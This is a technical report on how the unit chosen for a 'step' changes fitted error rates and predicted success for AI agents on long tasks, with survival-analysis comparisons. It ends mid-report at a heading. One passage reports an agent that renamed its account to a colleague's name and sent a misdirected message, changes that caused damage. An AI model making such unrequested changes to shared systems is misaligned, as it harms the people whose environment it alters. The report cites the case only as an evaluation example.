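# Defining a Step When Measuring the Length of AI Agent Tasks

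## The multiplicative model and its undefined unit

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads a task and a record of what has happened so far, takes an action such as running a program or editing a file, observes the result, and repeats until it declares the task finished or runs out of budget. Ordinary software, called a harness or scaffold, feeds the model text, carries out its requests and keeps the record. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

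Agents generally do worse on long tasks than on short ones, and much research tries to establish how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers usually measure length in steps, but they have used the word for very different things, including a token (the fragment of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes), a move in a puzzle, a click, and a minute of a human expert's time. A step is therefore whatever unit a given study uses to measure a task's length. Granularity is how finely that unit divides the task.

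### The model and what it assumes

A common account of failure on long tasks fits on one line. If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, then

success = p^n

In the multiplicative model, the probability that an agent completes a task is the product of the success probabilities of all the steps. If every step has the same success probability p, the agent completes an n-step task with probability p^n, and the per-step error rate is 1 − p. At an error rate of 1%, an agent finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

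*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) lists the formula's assumptions: every step has the same chance of success, the outcomes of steps are independent, and the agent never corrects itself, so a single error makes the task fail. The paper notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 argument in which he counted tokens.

The formula also runs backwards. To find the length H at which success has fallen to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), and so

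H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, H is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999. When errors are rare, ln(p) is very nearly minus the error rate, so the length at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that an improvement that looks negligible on a short test may greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

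H is counted in whatever unit p is defined over, which is easy to lose track of. Sinha and colleagues state their result for a task length in steps, but their proof treats H as a number of turns. Elsewhere in the paper, one turn (one call to the model and its reply) may contain several steps. The slip is harmless if each turn contains one step, but it would matter a great deal if each contained ten.

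A few results don't depend on the unit of length because it cancels. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the multiplicative model fixes the ratio between the lengths an agent can manage at two different success rates. The 80% length is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% length, whether length is measured in tokens or hours. Ord measures it in human completion time, which is the actual or estimated time a skilled person takes to do the task. He takes this unit from the research organisation METR, which defines an AI model's time horizon as the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%.

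Each of these assumptions can fail. Error rates often differ widely between steps. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning problems, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 could have near-zero error on most steps of a large puzzle and still fail more than half the time on a few hard ones. A single value of p can then fail to describe any step. For example, if 99 steps never fail and one fails half the time, the agent succeeds in 50% of its runs, and the formula gives a per-step error rate of 0.7%, which none of the steps has. Using the average of the measured error rates, 0.5%, predicts a success rate of 0.995^100, or 61%, instead of the actual 50%.

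The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently has also proved inaccurate where researchers have checked it. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives agents long chains of requests to software services and divides each chain into segments that an agent can also attempt separately. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments attempted separately, so the multiplicative model predicts that it will complete a chain of 20 segments about 35% of the time. It completed 72.7%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which checks a chain's final answer and state but checks earlier work only where later work depends on it, so an early mistake that affects nothing later can go unpenalized. The paper also reports that models that did well on the early segments of a session tended to do well on the later ones.

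The formula p^n does not specify how to measure p. One can measure it directly, by testing steps one at a time, or infer it, by taking the nth root of the success rate on the whole task. For gpt-5.5 on the same benchmark, the direct method gives an error rate of 5.1% per segment, while the inferred rate for the same segments is 1.6%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) could estimate their per-step rate directly from a random sample of steps because their puzzle has a known correct move at every point. Most work that people would like to give to agents has no such answer key, so the rate is usually inferred from success on the whole task.

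Agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for a coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Errors were survivable but made the next success less likely, which breaks two assumptions of the multiplicative model. The paper also gives a toy calculation in which an agent slips into a contaminated state with probability 3% per step, and from that state fails for good with probability 5% per step. If it never recovers, its chance of not having failed for good after 100 steps is about 0.1. If it recovers with probability 25% per step, the chance is about 0.6. The parameters are invented, but they show that the rate of slips alone may be a poor predictor of whether an agent fails.

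Without these assumptions, only a weaker product holds. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. The chance of getting through step n without a fatal failure is always (1 − hazard at step 1) × (1 − hazard at step 2) and so on up to n, whatever the hazards are and however they depend on what went before. The formula p^n is the case of a constant hazard. The usual data are success rates plotted against length across many different tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether the hazard changes during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve that seems to show the hazard falling during a task can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard, some high and some low.

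### One success rate, four error rates

Even if all the assumptions hold, the model does not define a step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives p^n for "a chosen decomposition into N steps", so someone has to choose the decomposition.

Suppose an agent completes a task in 60% of its attempts, and four observers measure the task's length in different units. The first counts 10 subgoals, which are intermediate states the agent must reach, however many actions each takes. The second counts 100 tool calls in the log, each a request by the model to run a program, query a service or change a file. The third counts the 120 minutes a skilled person needs, and the fourth counts 50,000 tokens. Each observer then solves p^n = 0.6 for p, using their own count as n.

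| Unit | Number in the task | Implied error rate per unit | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | 10 | 5% | 13.6 subgoals |
| Tool call | 100 | 0.5% | 136 tool calls |
| Human minute | 120 | 0.4% | 163 minutes |
| Token | 50,000 | 0.001% | 67,800 tokens |

The four error rates span a factor of about 5,000, though they describe the same agent on the same task. All four fit the evidence perfectly because each observer fitted one number to one fact. They also give the same H, since every entry in the last column is 1.36 times the length of the original task. Because the same agent could be described as having "a 5% error rate" or "a 0.001% error rate", an error rate quoted without its unit doesn't measure reliability.

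People quote such rates anyway. Computer Weekly reported a remark by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest" and leaves the correctness of the answer to chance. Under the multiplicative model the odds are even worse, because the probability of completing every step correctly is 0.99^5000, or around 10^-22. But the remark doesn't include a unit, so we can't tell how bad the imagined system is. If a step is a token, the system has an even chance of making an error within 69 tokens, which is two or three sentences. If a step is a minute of skilled human work, the system has an even chance of completing more than an hour of that work without an error, and the 5,000 steps amount to about 83 hours.

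For a single task, the choice of unit doesn't matter. The observers can translate between their figures with a conversion rate, which is how many of one unit correspond to one of another on that task (here, 10 tool calls per subgoal and 500 tokens per tool call). The choice matters when they predict success on a different task. Suppose a second task also takes 100 tool calls but has 20 subgoals. The observer who counts tool calls predicts 60% success again, while the observer who counts subgoals predicts 36%. At most one of them is right, and they can't tell which from the first task.

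### The units in use

Evaluation logs tend to hold several counts, which can give very different impressions of the same run. The sample configurations in Anthropic's guide, for example, record turns, tool calls and total tokens for every attempt. Wang and colleagues, who conclude that "no single step count defines a long task," describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague. It renamed the account it was using to the colleague's name, sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and its log has 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. The agent made two changes to the outside world, the renaming and the misdirected message, and these caused the damage.

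The main candidates differ in who can do the counting and when.

| Unit | What one counts | Who can count it | Known before the run? | Depends on the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One fragment of text read or written by the model | Anyone with the model's log | No | Yes, on how the model divides text and how much it writes |
| Operation | One elementary piece of work inside a turn, such as one lookup and addition | The designer of the task | Yes, if the designer prescribes the procedure | No, under the same condition |
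| Turn | One call to the model and its reply | Anyone with the harness log | Only if the experimenter sets the number | Yes, on model and harness |
| Tool call | One request to run a program, query a service or change a file | Anyone with the harness log | No | Yes; one script can replace fifty calls |
| Environment action | One input that the environment accepts, such as a click or keystroke | Anyone with the environment's log | Sometimes, as a minimum | Yes, through the route it takes |
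| Puzzle move | One legal change to the state of a puzzle | Anyone who knows the rules | Yes, where a shortest solution is known | Only if one counts the moves made |
| Subgoal | One intermediate state that the agent must reach | An expert who writes the list | Yes | No, unless the agent finds a way around one |
| Human minute | One minute of a skilled person's work | Someone who times people, or estimates | Yes | No, though it depends on the person |

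Some of the hedging in the last two columns comes from the difference between required and realised length. The required length of a task is the smallest number of steps in which a competent policy (a rule for choosing what to do next) could complete it. The realised length is the number of steps an agent took in a particular run, including detours and retries. In an example from Wang and colleagues, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

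If an agent succeeds on that task 60% of the time, its implied error rate per operation is 2.5% over the 20 required operations and 0.6% over the 80 realised ones. Counting realised operations therefore makes an agent that takes many unnecessary steps look more reliable per step than one that succeeds just as often without them.

A good unit would therefore have to be countable before the agent starts, so that it can be used for prediction. That rules out tokens and tool calls for most real work, unless somebody can estimate the required number beforehand. The unit would also have to be the same for all agents, or a comparison of their error rates would partly reflect differences in writing style. Subgoals and human minutes meet these requirements better, but someone has to judge where one subgoal ends or whom to time. Even an agreed count may not make agents comparable, because two agents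 can face the same number of steps but different amounts of difficulty. In *LEAD*, the hard steps of a puzzle were often hard for one model and not for another.

The most demanding requirement for a unit is that an error rate fitted on some tasks should roughly predict the success rate on other tasks that differ in kind and in number of steps. Any unit can reproduce the 60% in the example above, but whether it meets this requirement has to be tested by experiment.

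Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, does not require counting steps. It estimates task difficulty and solver ability together from a table of successes and failures, so a task that no one has attempted has no difficulty score unless the analyst ties difficulty to something measurable beforehand, such as how long the task takes a human.

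## How the choice of unit changes a fitted error rate

A single formula converts an error rate per tool call into an error rate per subgoal or per minute. The change of unit can affect predictions, depending on the conversion rate and especially on whether that rate is the same for every task.

### Merging steps

Suppose the multiplicative model holds with a per-step error rate of e. If an observer starts counting m small steps as one large step, the agent completes the large step only by completing all m small ones. It does so with probability (1 − e)^m, so the error rate of a large step is

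E = 1 − (1 − e)^m

If each tool call fails independently with probability e, and a block of m calls fails when any of its calls fails, then the block's error rate is E = 1 − (1 − e)^m. An agent that fails 0.5% of its calls will therefore fail 4.9% of blocks of 10 calls and 39.4% of blocks of 100. For short blocks, E is close to m × e, but E can't exceed 1, so m × e overestimates it by more as blocks get longer. Solving for e gives the per-call error rate, e = 1 − (1 − E)^(1/m).

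If m is the same for every task, merging steps doesn't change the predicted success rate. A task with n small steps has n/m large ones, and (1 − E)^(n/m) equals (1 − e)^n. The change is like switching from miles to kilometres. Ord makes this point about his model, which has a constant hazard per human minute. In that model, one can treat a job as a single 60-minute task, as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task and forty 1-minute ones, because only the total human time affects the chance of success.

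Error rates themselves don't convert like miles, since doubling the size of a block doesn't double E. A quantity that does is

r = −ln(1 − e)

which one might call the continuous rate, by analogy with continuously compounded interest. For an error rate of 0.5% per call, r is 0.00501 per call and 0.0501 per block of ten calls, exactly ten times as much. The chance of completing n calls is exp(−r·n). Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, part of his Princeton notes on statistical modelling, draws the underlying distinction: when time comes in discrete steps, the hazard is a conditional probability and not a rate.

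A designer can use the inverse formula to work out how reliable each step has to be. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* analyses a system that checks each intermediate result and retries until one passes. To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ over N steps in the worst case, the share of wrong results among those that pass must be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). With δ at 5%, that is 0.51% for a task cut into 10 steps and 0.051% if it is cut into 100. Cutting the task ten times finer therefore helps only if it reduces the share of wrong results by more than a factor of about ten. According to the paper, smaller steps can be easier to check but require more checks.

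Merging still works when the steps in a block differ in difficulty. E is then one minus the product of their individual chances of success, and the inverse formula returns only an average. Merging gives wrong results if the agent can repair mistakes within a block, or if successes cluster, as they did in *APIFlow-Bench*. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of operations per turn, which allows a direct test of the formula.

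### Comparing two models

Even with a fixed conversion rate, changing the unit can change how much better one model looks than another. In an example invented for this report, model A fails 1% of its steps and model B fails 2%, so model B seems to make twice as many errors. If a benchmark scores the same work in blocks of 50 steps, model A fails 39.5% of the blocks and model B fails 63.6%, which is only 1.6 times as many. The ratio between the two models' odds of failing (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) rises instead.

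| Steps merged into one | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate | Ratio of error rates | Ratio of odds | Ratio of −ln(1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 1.61 | 2.67 | 2.01 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 98.2% | 1.13 | 8.64 | 2.01 |

Only the last column stays the same when the unit changes. It is also the ratio between the task lengths at which the two models succeed half the time, which are 69 steps for model A and 34 for model B.

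Choosing the length of a benchmark's tasks amounts to choosing a row of this table. On 200-step tasks, one could accurately report either that model B fails 13% more often than model A or that model A succeeds nearly eight times as often as model B. A reader could learn little from either statement about 10-step tasks.

Medical statisticians met the same problem decades ago. A patient dies at a particular moment, but the records may give only the month or the year. The standard way to compare patients is the proportional hazards model, in which each patient's hazard is a common baseline multiplied by a factor that depends on characteristics such as treatment. Prentice and Gloeckler (1978), in *Regression Analysis of Grouped Survival Data with Application to Breast Cancer Data*, adapted the model to records that group times of death into intervals.

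Rodríguez shows why grouping leaves the factor alone. If one patient's hazard is θ times another's at every moment, the first patient's chance of surviving any interval is the other's chance raised to the power θ. Put in terms of the two AI models,

1 − E_B = (1 − E_A)^θ

Merging two intervals multiplies the survival chances on each side of the equation, and θ stays the same. Taking logarithms twice turns the equation into a sum:

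ln(−ln(1 − E_B)) = ln(−ln(1 − E_A)) + ln(θ)

Statisticians call the transformation ln(−ln(1 − E)) the complementary log-log. In the example, θ is 2.01, so the models differ by 0.70 on this scale in every row of the table.

The logistic model assumes instead that the factor multiplies the odds. Its estimate of the difference between the AI models is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which rises from 0.70 for single steps to 0.98 for blocks of 50 and 2.16 for blocks of 200. O'Reilly's *The Complementary Log-Log Model for Continuous-Time Processes*, an extract from a survival analysis textbook, warns that going from months to years changes the logistic model fundamentally, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable. Rodríguez quotes a classic text that calls the complementary log-log model "the uniquely appropriate one" for grouped data of this kind. He adds that researchers use the logistic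 model much more often, probably because more of them know it and more software supports it.

In a logistic regression on logged step failures, the estimated gap between models depends on how finely the log divides the work. METR's time horizon curve is also logistic, but it doesn't have this problem. It relates success on whole tasks to the logarithm of human time, so changing the unit from minutes to hours only shifts the curve sideways.

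Treating θ as constant is an assumption, and it may be a poor one for AI models. It requires model B to be worse than model A by the same factor at every step, but in the puzzle experiments in *LEAD*, some steps were hard for one model and easy for another. A measured θ would then be an average that depends on the mix of steps.

### Tasks with different conversion rates

A minute of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tool calls. Suppose an agent fails 0.5% of its tool calls whatever the task, and two tasks each take a skilled person 60 minutes. One is a reading task that requires 20 tool calls, and the other is a debugging task that requires 200. (A real run may take more.) The agent completes the reading task 90.5% of the time and the debugging task 36.7% of the time, an average of 63.6%.

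An analyst who knows only the human times sees two 60-minute tasks with an average success rate of 63.6%, and fits a constant error rate of −ln(0.636)/60, or 0.0075 per minute. For tasks twice as long of the same two kinds, the analyst predicts a success rate of 0.636 squared, or 40.4%. The longer reading task requires 40 calls, and the agent completes it 81.8% of the time. The longer debugging task requires 400 calls, and the agent completes it 13.5% of the time. The actual average is therefore 47.6%.

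| Human minutes | Reading task | Debugging task | True average | Prediction from a constant rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.1% | 60.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| 60 | 90.5% | 36.7% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| 120 | 81.8% | 13.5% | 47.6% | 40.4% |
| 240 | 67.0% | 1.8% | 34.4% | 16.3% |
| 480 | 44.8% | 0.03% | 22.4% | 2.7% |

At 480 minutes the prediction is too low by a factor of eight, even though the multiplicative model holds exactly for each task.

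The gap at 120 minutes arises because the analyst averages the two success rates before squaring them. Doubling a task's length squares its success rate, so the true average is the mean of the two squares. This is larger than the square of the mean by the variance of the success rates, here 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. The error grows as the conversion rate varies more between tasks.

The averages also misrepresent the hazard. If the "true average" column is read as the survival curve of a single process, the hazard starts at 0.92% per minute and falls to 0.60% by 60 minutes and 0.21% by 240 minutes. It falls because almost all the successes by 240 minutes come from reading tasks, which were safer per minute from the start, not because the agent has become more careful. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

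The effect also shortens the task lengths at which the agent is highly reliable. In the example, average success falls to 80% at 26 minutes and to 50% at 108 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. A constant hazard per minute would give 0.32. Ord cites METR's measurements of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. He considers that close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data, and he may be right. Variation in conversion rates would also lower the ratio, and so would a hazard that actually fell during each task.

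Engineers who study how machines wear out face the same choice of unit. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, note that an aircraft's age can be measured in years, flight hours or landings. Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, describes a study that assumed each car accumulates mileage at its own constant rate. If cars fail at a constant rate per mile, a failure rate per year estimated from a mixed fleet will seem to fall as the cars age, because the heavily driven ones break down early and leave the sample. For agents, tool calls per human minute correspond to miles per year.

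Tool calls are the better unit here only because the example assumes a constant hazard per call. If the agent instead had a constant hazard per human minute, an analyst who counted tool calls would make the corresponding mistake of pooling tasks that need equal numbers of calls but different amounts of human time.

### The shape of the curve

In the example, each kind of task kept its own conversion rate as it got longer. The rate might also change with length. Longer projects could involve proportionally more reading between actions, or proportionally more checking and rework. A simple way to represent this is to let the number of tool calls n grow as a power of the human time t:

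n = c·t^a

If a is 1, a task that takes twice as long requires twice as many calls. If a is below 1 it requires fewer than twice as many, and if a is above 1 it requires more. The following derivation is original, though it takes only one substitution. With a constant error rate e per call, and r = −ln(1 − e) as before,

success = (1 − e)^n = exp(−r·c·t^a) = exp(−k·t^a), where k = r·c

This is a Weibull curve, which is standard in survival analysis, with shape parameter a. If we treat it as the survival curve of a single process running in human time, the hazard per minute is k·a·t^(a−1). This hazard is constant when a = 1, falls with t when a is below 1, and rises with t when a is above 1. Suppose again that the agent fails 0.5% of its calls and that a 60-minute task requires 100 calls.

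| a | Calls required at 15, 60 and 240 minutes | Success at 15, 60 and 240 minutes | Apparent hazard per minute at 15 and 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44, 100, 230 | 80%, 61%, 32% | 0.87%, 0.29% |
| 1.0 | 25, 100, 400 | 88%, 61%, 13% | 0.84%, 0.84% |
| 1.4 | 14, 100, 696 | 93%, 61%, 3% | 0.67%, 2.04% |

The hazard per call is the same in all three rows, but someone who measures in human minutes will conclude that the agent gets safer, stays the same, or gets worse as it goes along, depending on how the number of calls scales with time. *Alternative time scales for systems with random usage* (Finkelstein, 2004) reports a related result for machines, where random variation in how heavily people use them can change the shape of the failure rate.

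In February 2026, Ord abandoned his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shapes of around 0.6. He took this to mean that the hazard declines during a task. But as the row for a = 0.6 shows, the same shape would also appear if agents failed at a constant rate per action and longer tasks required fewer actions per minute.

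On that explanation, the hazard per minute needn't fall during any individual task. If agents face the calls at an even pace, the hazard stays at 1.45% per minute throughout the 15-minute task and at 0.48% per minute throughout the 240-minute task. The curve across tasks still slopes as if the hazard fell during a task.

Reading the curve as the history of one task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that a task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task. An agent would then be as likely to fail a 15-minute task as to fail in the first 15 minutes of a four-hour one. METR's data can't test this because they never include the same task at two lengths.

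In real tasks, c probably varies from task to task and a probably differs from 1. If a is the same for all tasks and c is unrelated to their length, the formula above has the same form as the model Zhao fits. (The connection to tool calls is this report's own observation; Zhao works with hazards and doesn't specify what accumulates.) Zhao proves that in this model the shape of the pooled curve is only a lower bound on the shape for individual tasks. A pooled shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a task-level shape of 0.6, 1, or 2. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53.

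Zhao examines the task-level shape by comparing repeated runs of the same task with single runs of longer tasks. Completing a task twice in a row is harder than completing it once, and the comparison shows how much longer a task must be for a single run to be equally hard. With a constant hazard, it must be exactly twice as long. In the reading and debugging example, the agent succeeds on both runs of a 60-minute task 47.6% of the time, which matches its success rate on a single run of a 120-minute task. If the shape is above 1, the equally hard task is less than twice as long.

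When Zhao applied this to METR's data, the results tended to count against a declining hazard. For each of the five strongest models in METR's first data release, comparing runs launched at different times gave a 95% interval entirely on the side indicating a shape above 1. Results from the later release were less clear. Nine of its ten strongest models gave the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, rather than tasks whose length it had estimated. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

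Zhao points out that even a shape above 1 would have two possible explanations. The hazard may rise as a task proceeds, for instance because mistakes compound. Or the difficulty of a task for the agent may grow faster than the time it takes a human, which is the case described above where a is greater than 1. To tell these apart, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on shortened and full versions of the same task.

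### Which statements survive

Several rules of thumb from the multiplicative model hold only in the unit in which the hazard is constant. One is that halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can handle. If the hazard is constant per tool call, this is very nearly true of length in tool calls, but length in human minutes grows by a factor of 2^(1/a), which is 3.2 if a is 0.6 and 1.6 if a is 1.4. Another is that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 of its 50% length. With the same constant hazard, this holds in tool calls, but in minutes the ratio is 0.15 if a is 0.6 and 0.45 if a is 1.4.

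The choice of unit also changes trends over time. In the 2025 data that Ord used, the 50% time horizon doubled every 7 months. If the horizon were measured in tool calls, it would still grow exponentially, but it would double every 7/a months, which is about 12 months if a is 0.6 and 5 months if a is 1.4. The 12-month and 5-month figures are this report's own calculations for hypothetical values of a.

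The table below sorts the statements for a switch from tool calls to human minutes, assuming that the agents have a constant error rate per tool call and that the mix of task types is the same at every task length.

| Statement | Same conversion rate for all tasks | Rate differs between tasks but not with length | Rate changes with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is more reliable | Survives | Survives | Survives |
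| How many times as often one model fails per step | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The ratio between two models' 50% lengths | Survives | Survives | Changes |
| The doubling time of the 50% length | Survives | Survives | Changes |
| The 80% length is 0.32 of the 50% length | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| The hazard is constant | Survives | Fails for the pooled curve | Fails |
| Success on longer tasks, predicted from a constant rate | Survives | Fails | Fails |

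An analyst can check whether a unit is suitable without knowing the hazard in advance. According to Duchesne, a good time scale is one on which items of the same age have similar chances of survival, even if other measures of their use differ. For agents, this means comparing tasks that have the same length in one unit and different lengths in another. In the running example, a 60-minute debugging task and a 600-minute reading task both require 200 tool calls, and the agent completes each 36.7% of the time. Minutes fail the check, because two 60-minute tasks have success rates of 90.5% and 36.7%. If neither unit passes on real tasks, a combination of the two might. Duchesne's thesis develops methods for estimating such combined scales from failure data, including weighted sums of time and use.

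## Counting tokens in LeCun's compounding-error argument

The best-known version of the multiplicative model uses the smallest unit, the token. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, and a common word may be one token and a rare word several. A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the same computation again. Such models are called autoregressive because each prediction takes the model's own earlier output as input.

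LeCun argued in 2023 that such models are "doomed". *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a keynote he gave that July, records the formula, and LeCun (2024) showed the slide in a Harvard lecture of the same name. It pictures a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer out of the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

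P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The slide concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He had added that assumption to the slide by the time of *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025). However, the formula only needs a constant hazard per token, so independence matters less than it seems. Deciding what counts as a wrong token is a more serious problem.

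### What a wrong token would be

A token is rarely right or wrong by itself. Writing "large" instead of "big" is harmless in an essay but makes a quotation inaccurate. In LeCun's argument, a token is wrong if no acceptable answer begins with the text up to and including that token, so the acceptable answers must be defined first. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same kind of decay, lets the standard depend on the task. For code it may be an exact match or a passed test suite, and for prose it may be similarity of meaning. The same model writing the same text can therefore have different values of e under different standards.

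The argument also makes errors irreparable by definition, because a token counts as wrong only if no acceptable answer can follow it. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then corrects itself to 408. Under a lenient rule that grades only the final answer, "398" was not a wrong token, because the model could still reach an acceptable answer. Under a strict rule that requires every statement to be true, "398" was wrong and no correction helps. Very few tokens before the final answer are fatal under the lenient rule, so e, the error rate per token, must be tiny. The argument sounds alarming when one combines the frequency of slips under the strict rule with the lenient rule's definition of success.

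### Repairing a mistake

One can instead ask empirically whether models repair their errors. In *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online debate about the argument, one commenter holds that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and fix it. The chance of error then rises and later falls, whereas under (1 − e)^n it can only rise as n grows.

Another participant replies that models learn from human text, which contains few examples of recovery from a model's own kind of mistake. A model that wrongly writes "the queen was captured" in a chess commentary will carry on as if that were true. He also calculates that if the model's predictions differ from human writing by a fixed amount per token, the probability that a human would have produced its text, relative to typical human text, shrinks exponentially with length. The calculation is sound, but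 it measures resemblance to human writing, and text that a person would be unlikely to write can still be correct.

The worry about missing examples is probably weaker now, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including its mistakes. OpenAI claims that its o1 model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" (quoted in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025), but OpenAI is describing its own product.

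*Cliff Tokens* (2026) identifies single tokens at which a model's chance of eventually solving a mathematics problem drops, and calls them cliffs. For each solution, the model wrote 64 new continuations from the first cliff, with the cliff token kept in place. At least one continuation reached the right answer in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. Correct solutions also contain cliffs, with an average of 0.49 per correct solution for the small model Llama-3.2-1B.

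So a model can often still succeed after a bad token, but 64 attempts is a generous test because an agent normally gets only one. If a cliff leaves a 2% chance of success, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 independent continuations will succeed.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes an alternative model in which the text moves between an on-track and an off-track state and can recover at each step. If a language model goes off track with probability 1% per token and recovers with probability 10%, its chance of being on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, as the text gets longer. The original formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. Miranda suggests fitting both models to success rates at different lengths, but reports no results.

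### Where errors fall

The remaining premise is that every token carries the same risk. Long addition is a good test of this because each digit has a known correct value. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that some models make an important class of errors at what it calls close carries, which occur in about 20% of columns. For problems with exactly 15 close carries, the experimenters fitted one error probability per close carry and compared the predicted position of the first such error with the observed one. Some models' results were consistent with an independent chance of error at each close carry, although several models did better than that at the last one.

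The multiplicative model can work, then, if the unit is a place where the language model errs. Counting digits would work about as well for randomly chosen sums, because close carries make up a steady share of the columns. The two counts would give different predictions for sums chosen to have unusually many or few close carries.

Other repetitive tasks don't fit the formula even approximately. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on them falls faster than exponentially beyond a certain length, typically between 10 and 300, and suggests this is because errors at different positions influence one another. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute errors on such tasks to small inaccuracies inside the model that add up until they cross a threshold. Dropping LeCun's assumptions can therefore lower the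 predicted accuracy as well as raise it.

### The key-token reply

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give the most developed reply to LeCun. They divide tokens into two groups. Key tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, and include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. The others follow from grammar and the words nearby. If k of the n tokens are key, the formula becomes

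P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest, which they expect to approach zero as context builds up.

They put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%. Their main support is a study by Fang and co-authors, which compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. They say the study found that the long context made a substantial difference for about 9% of tokens. How well models predicted those tokens correlated strongly with their performance on long-context tasks (−0.96, negative because a lower prediction score is better), while prediction of the other 91% had almost no correlation with it. They also cite work in which changing a well-chosen 5% to 10% of tokens flipped a model's decision.

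They then suggest that k grows more slowly than n, because even a book depends on a limited number of critical decisions. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the success rate falls as a power of length. If k grows with the square root of n, the success rate falls faster than that but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, the success rate stops falling.

The evidence that only a small share of tokens are key is much stronger than the evidence that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k is 0.09n, and the new formula is still exponential in n, with a smaller rate. When Arbuzov and colleagues turn to the evidence, they describe the ratio k/n as "small and stable", which can't be true over a wide range of lengths if k grows more slowly than n. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and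 the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that their curves are based on argument rather than fitted to data.

The share of tokens that count as key depends on the threshold. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context length made more than 40% of tokens at least slightly easier to predict in almost all settings. The predictive value of key tokens may also be limited to long documents. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested Fang's measure on different styles of written reasoning, using Gemma-3 4B. The measure gave correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary measure, which weights all tokens equally. The paper notes that its texts may have been too short for Fang's measure to help.

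Sampling several answers and taking the most common one can raise accuracy even if every token carries the same risk of error, because wrong answers can differ from one another while right answers agree. So they are wrong to claim that uniform errors would rule out the 17.9-percentage-point gain this method produced on a set of school mathematics problems.

### Forking tokens

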